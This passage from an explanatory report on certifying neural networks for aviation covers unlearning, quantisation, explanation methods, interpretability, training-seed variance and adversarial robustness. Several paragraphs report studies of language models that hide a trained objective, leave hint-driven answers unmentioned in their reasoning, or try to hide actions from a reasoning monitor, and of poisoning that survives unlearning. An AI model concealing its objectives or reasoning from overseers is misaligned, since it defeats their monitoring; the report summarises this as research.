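Here L_forget is the ordinary loss on those data, so each step makes the network worse at them. The rule has no stopping point, and it changes weights that the network also uses for other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports language-model experiments in which gradient ascent alone reduced the score to zero both on the unwanted text and on related material the model should have kept. Developers therefore usually add a second training term that rewards good performance on data they want to keep. Other methods continue training on the good data or retrain only the last few layers.

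Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods on an image classifier and a language model. They "poisoned" a small part of the training data, altering it to cause particular faults, and then gave each method the exact examples to remove. No method removed every kind of poison when allowed up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

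Average accuracy may not reveal a failure to unlearn. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 70 percent. Further training on the good images raised it to 87 percent, close to the 89 percent of a network retrained without the poisoned images. But the same training typically failed against poisons that made the network misclassify a few chosen images. A detector could likewise recover its average performance and still miss gliders.

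The usual audit for unlearning can also miss such failures. It checks whether a network has a suspiciously low loss on the removed examples, which would suggest that it trained on them. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test. They added faint random noise ξ to some training images, kept a record of it, and removed those images after training. They then calculated for each image

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

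where ε is the standard deviation of the noise, and g measures how strongly the network's loss responds to each pixel of the original image. If no trace of the noise remains, the values of I should average about zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 750 images, the average would have a standard error of about 0.04, so even an average of 0.1 would be good evidence of a trace. Most of the methods did well in the usual audit, but the noise test found traces after all of them.

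One explanation the researchers tested is that the poison moves the weights in directions that training on good images hardly affects. In a simple linear model, the steps computed from good data were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison, so more training on good data would do little to remove it.

Because these poisons were designed to do harm, the results may overstate the difficulty of correcting ordinary labelling errors. *MUBox* (2025) reports a case closer to the contractor's mistake, in which researchers mislabelled thousands of images and then tried to remove their effect. One method preserved accuracy when it removed 2,500 images but not when it removed 5,000.

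### Recovery through rounding

A detector that passes its tests after a removal may change again when engineers convert it for the computer on board, because the conversion often rounds the weights. This rounding is called quantisation. With N bits per weight, the distance between neighbouring values is

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the rounding steps are 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. If a removal method changes another weight from 0.312 to 0.304, 4-bit rounding turns both values into 0.3 and erases the change. With 8 bits, they become about 0.313 and 0.306, so most of the change remains. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of 0.008 alters the 4-bit value only about 8 percent of the time.

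Removal methods tend to make small changes because larger ones would damage other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on language models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Methods designed to protect other abilities left an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge, but after 4-bit quantisation, 83 percent of the unwanted knowledge was present. Quantising to 8 bits had almost no effect, and two more sophisticated 4-bit methods did no better than simple rounding.

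A model retrained without the novels did not recover them in the same way. Its score for reproducing their text was 14.3 before 4-bit rounding and 13.6 afterwards. Rounding therefore does not create the knowledge, but it can cancel the small changes that hid it.

Zhang and colleagues made larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This greatly reduced recovery of that knowledge, but the results depended heavily on the settings. In one case, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

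Three papers support the diagnosis and offer remedies. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven unlearning methods on a language model. Rounding the weights to 8 bits was harmless, but simulated 4-bit rounding brought content back with the methods that had actually suppressed it. The method that suppressed content most effectively was also the most fragile. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training a small set of added weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead proposes searching for weights whose nearby values also suppress the content, so that rounding to them does not bring it back.

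Two other methods also remained fairly effective at 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of the removed knowledge, though the model became somewhat less useful. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. That is still below the 33.1 that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same benchmark for a model retrained without the articles, which is the right comparison for a removal because even a retrained model does not score zero.

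All these results concern language models, and a detector stored at 8 bits might avoid the problem. Developers could also quantise first and remove the pattern afterwards. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) describes a method for this and claims to be the first to apply unlearning directly to quantised networks. People who try to recover removed knowledge have often succeeded, but an aircraft maker also has to worry about accidental recovery.

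### Lost performance is not erased information

Because gradient descent only reduces the current loss, networks can abruptly lose abilities they should keep, as in catastrophic forgetting, and also retain patterns they should lose. It neither protects old abilities nor removes the internal mechanisms of those that no longer affect the output.

Suppose part of the detector calculates a signal g, which is 1 when a glider is present and 0 otherwise. The detector's output for gliders is

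y = u × g,

where u is a single weight, initially 1. Training on mislabelled gliders could push u to 0, and the detector would then miss every glider. But the thousands of weights v that calculate g might hardly have changed. The slope of the loss with respect to any of them is

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂y) × u × (∂g/∂v),

which is zero when u is zero. Training can no longer change these weights through this output. A little further training that raises u would bring back the whole ability.

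A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost the underlying information. Any information that remains helps developers who want to restore an old ability, but those who want to remove one can't rely on the network's answers alone to confirm that it is gone. Information can still disappear if training continues for long enough or uses large enough steps. Jain and colleagues found that larger steps sometimes changed the network's internal calculations as well as its answers.

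### What an authority could accept

For safety, a leftover trace matters only if it can affect the system's behaviour, now or after a later change. Bourtoule and colleagues themselves consider exact unlearning stricter than necessary for undoing the effects of bad data. An authority could therefore accept a weaker standard, but average accuracy would not be enough.

For the mislabelled gliders, the safest course is to correct the labels, retrain from new random weights and verify the new detector. The authority would check the training records and ask for evidence that reviewers had found nearly all the errors. If an independent team checked 3,000 randomly chosen images from the corrected set and found no wrong labels, the remaining error rate would be below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. Up to about 100 labels could still be wrong, so the team should check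 all the images of gliders.

A company that bought a pretrained model may lack the data to retrain it. It would then have to show that an approximate method works, using a smaller model for which it has all the data. The company would train several copies without the unwanted images as a reference, train another copy with them, and apply the removal method to that copy. It should pass four tests:

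- **Behaviour on board.** After conversion to the format used in flight, the cleaned copy should miss gliders no more often than the reference copies do. Engineers could also report how many of the changed weights still differ after rounding, a measure that *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes.
- **Planted traces.** The unwanted images should include some with recorded noise, and the noise test should find no more trace of it than in the reference copies.
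- **Relearning.** When all the copies train briefly on the unwanted pattern, the cleaned copy should not learn it faster than the others.
- **Later updates.** The cleaned copy should still pass after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

A removal that works on a smaller model might fail on the large one, so the company would have to repeat the first and last tests on the actual product. No approximate method in the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues removed every kind of poison, so an authority would have good reason to reject an approximate removal for a critical function until it passes all four tests.

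The traffic rule calls for a different test, because the network doesn't need to lose the ability to turn right on red, which may still be legal in the next city. A wrapper that suppresses the turn where it is illegal would be enough if it worked reliably, though a conventional rule outside the network that blocks the turn would be easier to verify. An outside team would need thousands of independent trials without an illegal turn, including some at night, in rain and on streets outside the fine-tuning data, since a change of context can bring back an extinguished response in animals. The company would have to repeat the trials after every update to the network, even one unrelated to traffic lights.

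## Do explanations of networks meet the needs of certification?

Developers can remove a faulty pattern only after someone has noticed it. If the aircraft detector has learned a shortcut, such as looking for aircraft only against the sky, label checks and tests may miss it. An explanation of why the detector gave a particular score could reveal the shortcut, provided the explanation reflects what the network computed.

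### Who needs an explanation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Four groups need such information. For the aircraft detector, their questions might be:

| Who | Question | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the detector miss gliders in low sun? | Weeks |
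| Certification authority | Does it rely on anything that could fail in service? | Months |
| Pilot | Is the marker on the display real? | Seconds |
| Accident investigator | Why was there no marker before the collision? | Months, but only with recorded data |

EASA divides these needs into two kinds. Development and post-operational explainability serves developers, authorities and investigators, who want a detailed view of how the network works. It should help them connect inputs to outputs, find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. Operational explainability serves the people who use the system, and how much explanation they need depends on what the system does. EASA gives a display that marks other traffic as an example of a system that needs nothing beyond existing cockpit rules. The detector would feed this kind of display at first. Users begin to need explanations when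 a system recommends a decision, such as where to divert. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so the explanation can come afterwards.

One such adviser, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026. The company says the software is meant to let crews trace its reasoning, AVweb reports.

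EASA also requires applicants to ensure that explanations for users are valid, but its 2024 guidance gives no way to show this. The guidance includes heat maps in an illustrative list of possible methods for image networks. BSI's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* presents an international specification with guidance on which methods suit which purposes. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can gain full insight into a model. They also report that the FAA wants people to be able to understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, which could allow oversight without explanation. The evidence they list for the Collins cruise-level adviser includes no explanations for individual recommendations.

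### Dividing a score among features

Feature attribution divides credit for an output among the parts of the input. A popular method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the gains of a group among its members. Suppose the detector gives these scores to versions of one image:

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither wing nor tail | 0.1 |
| Wing only | 0.4 |
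| Tail only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the wing first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it after the tail raises it by 0.7. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

wing: (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5

tail: (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3.

The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full score and the score with neither part. An image with 10,000 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so programs sample some of them or treat patches of the image as single features. They must also replace a missing wing with something, such as grey or more sky, and the choice affects the result.

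Gradient-based methods instead calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and display these slopes as a heat map. A slope can mislead when the score has stopped rising. Suppose the score equals the contrast x of the aircraft up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although contrast produced the whole score.

Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image x. In words, the formula that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give for the attribution to pixel i is

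(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope for pixel i along the path).

In the contrast example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1. But if the baseline is black and a distant glider is also black, the first factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero for every pixel of the glider, so all the attribution goes to the sky. With a white baseline, most of it could go to the glider.

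### Heat maps that hardly depend on the network

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a useful heat map should change when the weights do. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heat map with the original (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They also compared the original maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both tests.

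Maps of plain slopes changed with the weights and labels, but maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly did. Guided backpropagation traces the slopes back through the network and discards negative signals. The resulting map resembles an outline of the object, which a simple edge-finding program can produce without any training. Such a map could trace a glider neatly even if the detector's weights were random.

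Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that left the slopes unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the choice of images also affects the result. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random network. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, so similar maps from trained and random networks are weaker evidence of a fault than they first appeared.

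Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network designed to be interpretable, and its maps changed greatly when the network's weights were randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. The test is still an easy-to-run minimum requirement, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks of the kind an aircraft maker would use.

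### Explanations that contradict each other

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists, 84 percent of whom had encountered it in their daily work. They also measured how much methods disagreed, for example by counting how many of the most important features two methods had in common.

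Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A slope shows the effect of a tiny change, and a Shapley value shows the average effect of adding a feature. But an applicant who can choose among ten methods could submit the one that happens to highlight the aircraft. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanations agree more. Agreement alone would not be enough to reassure a certifier, because methods can share a fault.

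### What attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit, which *PNAS* published in 2024. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

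Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, one whose members can bend in enough places, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing.

Suppose two detectors take contrast as their only input, and both score 0.1 at zero contrast and 0.9 at a contrast of 1. The first detector's score rises steadily, while the second's rises to 1.0 at a contrast of 0.8 and then falls. Integrated gradients gives contrast an attribution of 0.8 in both cases, because completeness requires the attribution of a single feature to equal the total change in score. Yet slightly more contrast would raise the first detector's score and lower the second's.

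The theorem shows that attribution can fail, but not how often it does on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, developers can test whether contrast helps by changing it and running the detector again. This is ordinary testing, and it works only for questions someone has thought to ask.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, since simple scores could hardly describe a very complicated function. It proves that attribution also fails for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. In the example of the wing and tail, an attribution of 0.5 suggests that removing the wing would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.4, but the score falls to 0.2 because the two parts count for more together. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes assigning credit to groups of features.

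### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Explanations of networks can meet developers' needs. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, consider it infeasible to inspect a heat map for every error. Their earlier tool, HUDD, takes the images a network got wrong and groups those with similar heat maps. An engineer who looks at a few from each group might notice, for instance, that a network that tracks drivers' gaze fails when an eye is closed. Their newer tool groups the images by features from a separate pretrained network, without heat maps, and gave better results overall. Retraining on images chosen this way improved accuracy by up to 35 percent. But both tools start from known errors, so they can't reveal a shortcut that hasn't yet caused any.

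Heat maps have helped expose real shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used them, among other methods, to find shortcuts in their COVID-19 networks, but poor results at other hospitals had already given them reason to look.

Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues showed 54 people heat maps and predictions from dog-breed classifiers, some of them deliberately defective, and asked whether the classifiers were fit for use. The participants relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right and failed to recognise defective models from the maps. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on planted shortcuts. Three kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing a shortcut the user did not already know about, especially an invisible one such as a slight background blur. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to shortcuts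 that a network did not use.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect on doctors and other clinicians in a randomised study, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 of them to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in described patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. They then saw advice from either a standard model or a systematically biased one, such as a model that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Some also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

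| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-rays, but showing the maps prevented little of the harm, and the difference of about two points could be due to chance. A pilot with seconds to decide would have less time to study such a map.

Even seeing exactly how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a simple formula. Those who could see the formula were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

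### Readable models by type of data

Rudin recommends avoiding unreliable explanations by using a model that people can read directly. How much accuracy this loses depends on the data.

On records such as age and blood pressure, a model that people can interpret may be as accurate as a neural network. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which of about 14,000 pneumonia patients would die. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simple statistical model. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues matched the network on these records with a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few curves for pairs of features. A doctor can inspect each curve separately.

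One option for images is a concept bottleneck, in which a deep network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and a simple final layer makes the prediction from those estimates alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck networks graded knee X-rays slightly more accurately than a standard network. In identifying 200 species of birds, the best bottleneck network made errors on 19.9 percent of images, compared with 17.5 percent for the standard network. When the researchers changed the backgrounds so that they no longer matched the species, the error rate rose to 63 percent for the standard network and about 50 percent for the bottleneck networks.

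This suggests that named concepts can reduce reliance on shortcuts, but people had to label 112 concepts for the birds. The concepts can also be unreliable. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that a network may not estimate a concept from the matching part of the image, so its estimate of "wing visible" could depend on the sky.

The accuracy gap between readable and standard models is wider when the readable model doesn't use named concepts. BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge presented in 2019, adds up evidence from small patches of an image, so anyone can see how much each patch contributed. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label for 87.6 percent of images, compared with about 93 percent for a standard network of similar design. An authority certifying a detector of distant gliders would have to weigh such a loss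 against the benefit of a readable model.

### Explanations with proofs

Formal verification can provide explanations that are certain within stated limits. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods for finding a set of features that guarantees the output however the other features change. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft whenever it finds a wing and either a tail or a canopy. If an image shows all three, the wing and tail are a sufficient explanation, because no change to the canopy can alter the result. The wing and canopy are also sufficient, so the methods need a further criterion, such as choosing the smallest set.

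VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett presented in 2023, works through an image one pixel at a time. It sets a pixel aside if a verification program can prove that changing that pixel, along with those already set aside, never changes the output. The remaining pixels are the explanation. The researchers tried it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway.

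An image of 10,000 pixels requires 10,000 such checks, each subject to the same size limits as other verification. The guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen ε. A reviewer may also be unable to tell from a scattered set of pixels, even a provably sufficient one, whether the network recognised a wing or a patch of sky.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculation that a network's weights perform. In small cases they have recovered all or most of it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network trained on addition with remainders had learned to convert numbers into rotations and combine the angles. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that detected cars by combining windows in the upper part of its view with wheels in the lower part. This looks like the design a certifier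 would hope to find in an aircraft detector, but the classifier's next layer spread the information about cars across neurons that mainly detected dogs.

Because one neuron often serves several purposes, researchers look for combinations of neurons that each represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity h of a layer as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction, and training makes nearly all the amounts a zero for any given input. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million such directions on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized language model at the time. Many directions matched recognisable concepts, and increasing their amounts changed the model's answers accordingly. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in that layer's activity, leaving up to a third unexplained.

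In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced chains of such features through a later model and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they were describing a simplified replacement for the model. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that a much simpler method beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave the autoencoders lower priority. OpenAI instead trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. The parts needed for a given task were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models, but training took far more compute.

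The unexplained part of a network matters more for certification than for research. Finding a sensible wing detector does not rule out a second path that relies on the sky, and that path might lie in the part nobody has explained.

### Written reasoning

Some driving models now write out their reasoning, as language models can. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, presented in 2025, generates a written reason before it plans a path. Anyone can read such text, but it is a faithful explanation only if it describes what determined the output.

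In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Separately, a model asked how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying the one. Tracing its internal features showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

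Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it because doing so requires no written reasoning. When a task requires writing out intermediate steps, the text is part of the calculation, and the models they tested struggled to hide their actions from a monitor. This supports using written reasoning to catch complicated misbehaviour, but it is less reassuring about a driving model that misses a pedestrian in a single pass through the network. Developers have also reported that the written reasoning of some recent models is harder to monitor than that of earlier ones.

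### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. London therefore asks for rigorous evidence that a system is reliable at a specific task, and would restrict its use to that task.

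The pneumonia project is the best-known counterexample. A rule-learning program trained on the same patients as the neural network produced the rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A system that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied them that care. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use the network, despite its accuracy. Tests on held-out records could not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in those records also survived more often.

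This case is consistent with London's argument. Predicting deaths under existing care and deciding who needs care are separate tasks, and the tests covered only the first. But a trial of the second would have endangered patients, whereas reading one rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk, provided the reader knew enough medicine to recognize it.

Whether certification needs explanations depends mainly on whether testing can demonstrate the required reliability in the conditions of use. For an aircraft detector that draws markers, it probably can, and an explanation would add little. For level A it cannot, because nobody can test for a billion hours. In that case, opponents of black boxes are right that tests may miss a network that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. But existing explanations may not reveal those reasons either, since people given heat maps also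 missed planted shortcuts.

### Testing explanations on planted faults

In a promising kind of experiment in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Interpretability and searching the training data both helped, so the result does not show what interpretability contributed alone.

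A trial for the aircraft detector could separate the two. An outside team would train 20 detectors with different planted shortcuts, including some invisible to the eye, and mix them with sound ones. One group of reviewers would get explanation tools, and another would spend the same time on extra tests. If the first group found 18 of the 20 shortcuts and the second found 9, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The team would also have to count how often each group rejected a sound detector. An explanation method that did well over several rounds would give EASA the missing evidence of validity, at least for development. If extra tests did as well, authorities should ask for those instead.

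Explanations need a separate trial with pilots. In a simulator, crews would see correct and false markers, with or without explanations. An explanation should help them reject false markers without slowing their response to correct ones.

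## How far behaviour depends on architecture and training choices

Explanations of a network's behaviour take the finished network as given. An authority can also ask why the developers built that network rather than another, and many of their choices have no good justification.

### Choices that no requirement dictates

A requirement to detect aircraft at three kilometres does not determine the number or type of layers in a network, the size of each training step (the learning rate), the order of the images, or the random seed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates the starting weights and other random choices. Developers make most of these choices by searching or copying. In a search, they train many versions and keep the one that does best on the validation data. Trying every combination of five values for six settings would take 5⁶, or 15,625, training runs, so they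 usually try a sample. When they copy, they take a published design that worked and leave most settings at their defaults.

People can choose training settings for weak reasons, and the random seed is an example. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, mention a common belief that 42 works better than other seeds. They compared it with four others on 13 language tasks and found that no seed was better in general. They also cite a review of 85 language-processing papers that found risky uses of seeds in more than half.

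DO-178C allows design decisions that no higher-level requirement calls for, but developers must record them as "derived requirements", give a reason for each, and pass them to the engineers who assess safety. For most network settings, the only reason developers can honestly give is that this version scored well. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to go further and show evidence about the possible side effects of each decision, because a choice made during training can harm a network's behaviour in ways that tests may not reveal. One such decision is to use a standard loss function, which ignores how dangerous a mistake is.

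### Networks that differ only in their seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) consider underspecification a key reason why learned systems often do unexpectedly badly in use. Underspecification means that models with equally good test scores can behave differently. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and changed only the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly equal scores on the ordinary images might therefore score 17 and 22 percent on the pixelated ones.

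Their medical example was a set of ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks performed about equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their performance varied more on a type absent from the training data. An increase in variation that large would arise by chance only about seven times in 1,000. A hospital with the new camera could get a better or worse network depending on the arbitrary random seed used in training.

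Seeds matter much less when the test conditions match the training conditions. Jordan (*On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, 2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but nearly all of that gap came from chance on particular images. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test set scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half, so picking the best of many seeds would have gained almost nothing.

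Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied between runs, excluding variation due to the particular choice of test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for images like the training data and 0.257 points for sketches of the same objects. Jordan does not know why accuracy varies more when the test images differ from the training data. One plausible reason is that the training photographs do not determine how a network should classify a sketch, so the result differs from run to run.

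The effect is not universal. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) repeated some of its experiments with new random seeds, using five kinds of model and three datasets of records such as health surveys, and found minimal variation even under distribution shift.

Fixing the seed does not make training fully repeatable. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights made networks disagree as much as changing the seed did. Jordan replicated the result, though it depended on how long training lasted. Valentin adds that proofs that training reaches the best possible solution generally do not apply, because its outcome is so random.

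An authority approves one frozen network, so differences between copies would do no harm if the tests covered every condition that matters. Comparing the copies can help find conditions that the tests miss. Developers of the aircraft detector could run ten copies on unlabelled recordings from many regions and collect more images wherever the copies disagreed. Like any ensemble, though, the copies might all agree on a wrong answer.

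### Seeds in large pretrained models

Starting from a pretrained model removes some of this variation. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model with five random seeds on each task. Pairs of these models agreed on 98.1 percent of examples when judging whether film reviews were positive, but on only about 68 percent when choosing the likelier of two causes or effects, where random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. Agreement tended to be lower on tasks with less training data, but the relationship was weak. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate differences between seeds in how strongly language models showed human-like reasoning biases.

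A larger model can vary more between training runs than a smaller one. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger.

In other experiments, models with more parameters succeeded more reliably. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last layer of a language model with random weights and retrained it, 80 times, on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the copies with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group never learned to answer in the right format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored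 around that level or above.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar splits in Pythia language models trained from scratch. *PolyPythias* (2025) had extended these models to ten seeds at each of five sizes. With some seeds, the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the models learned to do so with all ten seeds, though at different times. The skill appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model saved shortly before this point, that version gained most of the skill.

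These results support the case for scale, but only for skills that a model is large enough to learn reliably. Whether it learns a skill near the edge of its ability may still depend on the seed. Zhao and colleagues found in small models that the probability of success rose gradually with size, even where a single series of models seemed to improve suddenly. If recognising a glider against snow is such a skill for the aircraft detector, the detector might learn it in one training run but not in the next, with little effect on its average score. Developers can rarely check this for the largest models because repeating a training run costs so much.

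### Small changes to the input

Adversarial examples show that a network's behaviour can also change sharply when an image is altered, even if a person can't see the difference.

Such small changes can have large effects because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. Suppose that changing any pixel by one brightness step moves a neuron's sum up or down by 0.01. If 10,000 pixels change by one step at random, most of the effects cancel and the sum typically moves by about 1. If all the effects go in the same direction, it moves by 100. Random sensor noise is therefore much less dangerous than a deliberately chosen change of the same size. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that this weakness may come from how networks separate classes in high-dimensional spaces, and not only from poor training.

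Natural changes can also cause errors. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that labelled a monkey as a person after someone added a guitar to the picture. They warn that a detector may detect an object in one video frame and miss it in the next, although the scene has barely changed.

The usual defence, adversarial training, adds altered images to the training data. Researchers often measure the result on CIFAR-10 and let each colour value change by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the highest published scores. This score is empirical, meaning that it was measured against a standard set of attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it. A certified score counts only images that the network is proven to classify correctly under every change within the limit. Bohang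 Zhang and colleagues achieved one of the best certified scores in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022).

| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct despite small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.8% | 0%, empirical |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7%, empirical |
| Bohang Zhang and colleagues | 54.8% | 40.4%, certified |

Training on additional synthetic images raised the certified score to about 42 percent in 2023, but the certified network still gets almost half of the ordinary images wrong. The empirically robust network is only about one point less accurate on ordinary images than the standard network in the table, but about six points less accurate than the best ordinary networks, which exceed 99 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues also needed huge amounts of synthetic data and computing. They predict that with further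 scaling, accuracy on altered images would level off near 90 percent. They estimate that people would reach about the same limit, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

Abrecht and colleagues note that adversarial training may make a network less robust to some natural disturbances, such as certain kinds of noise or weather. An aircraft maker would have to decide whether protection against a rare attacker justifies missing more aircraft in haze.

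### From the trained network to the one on board

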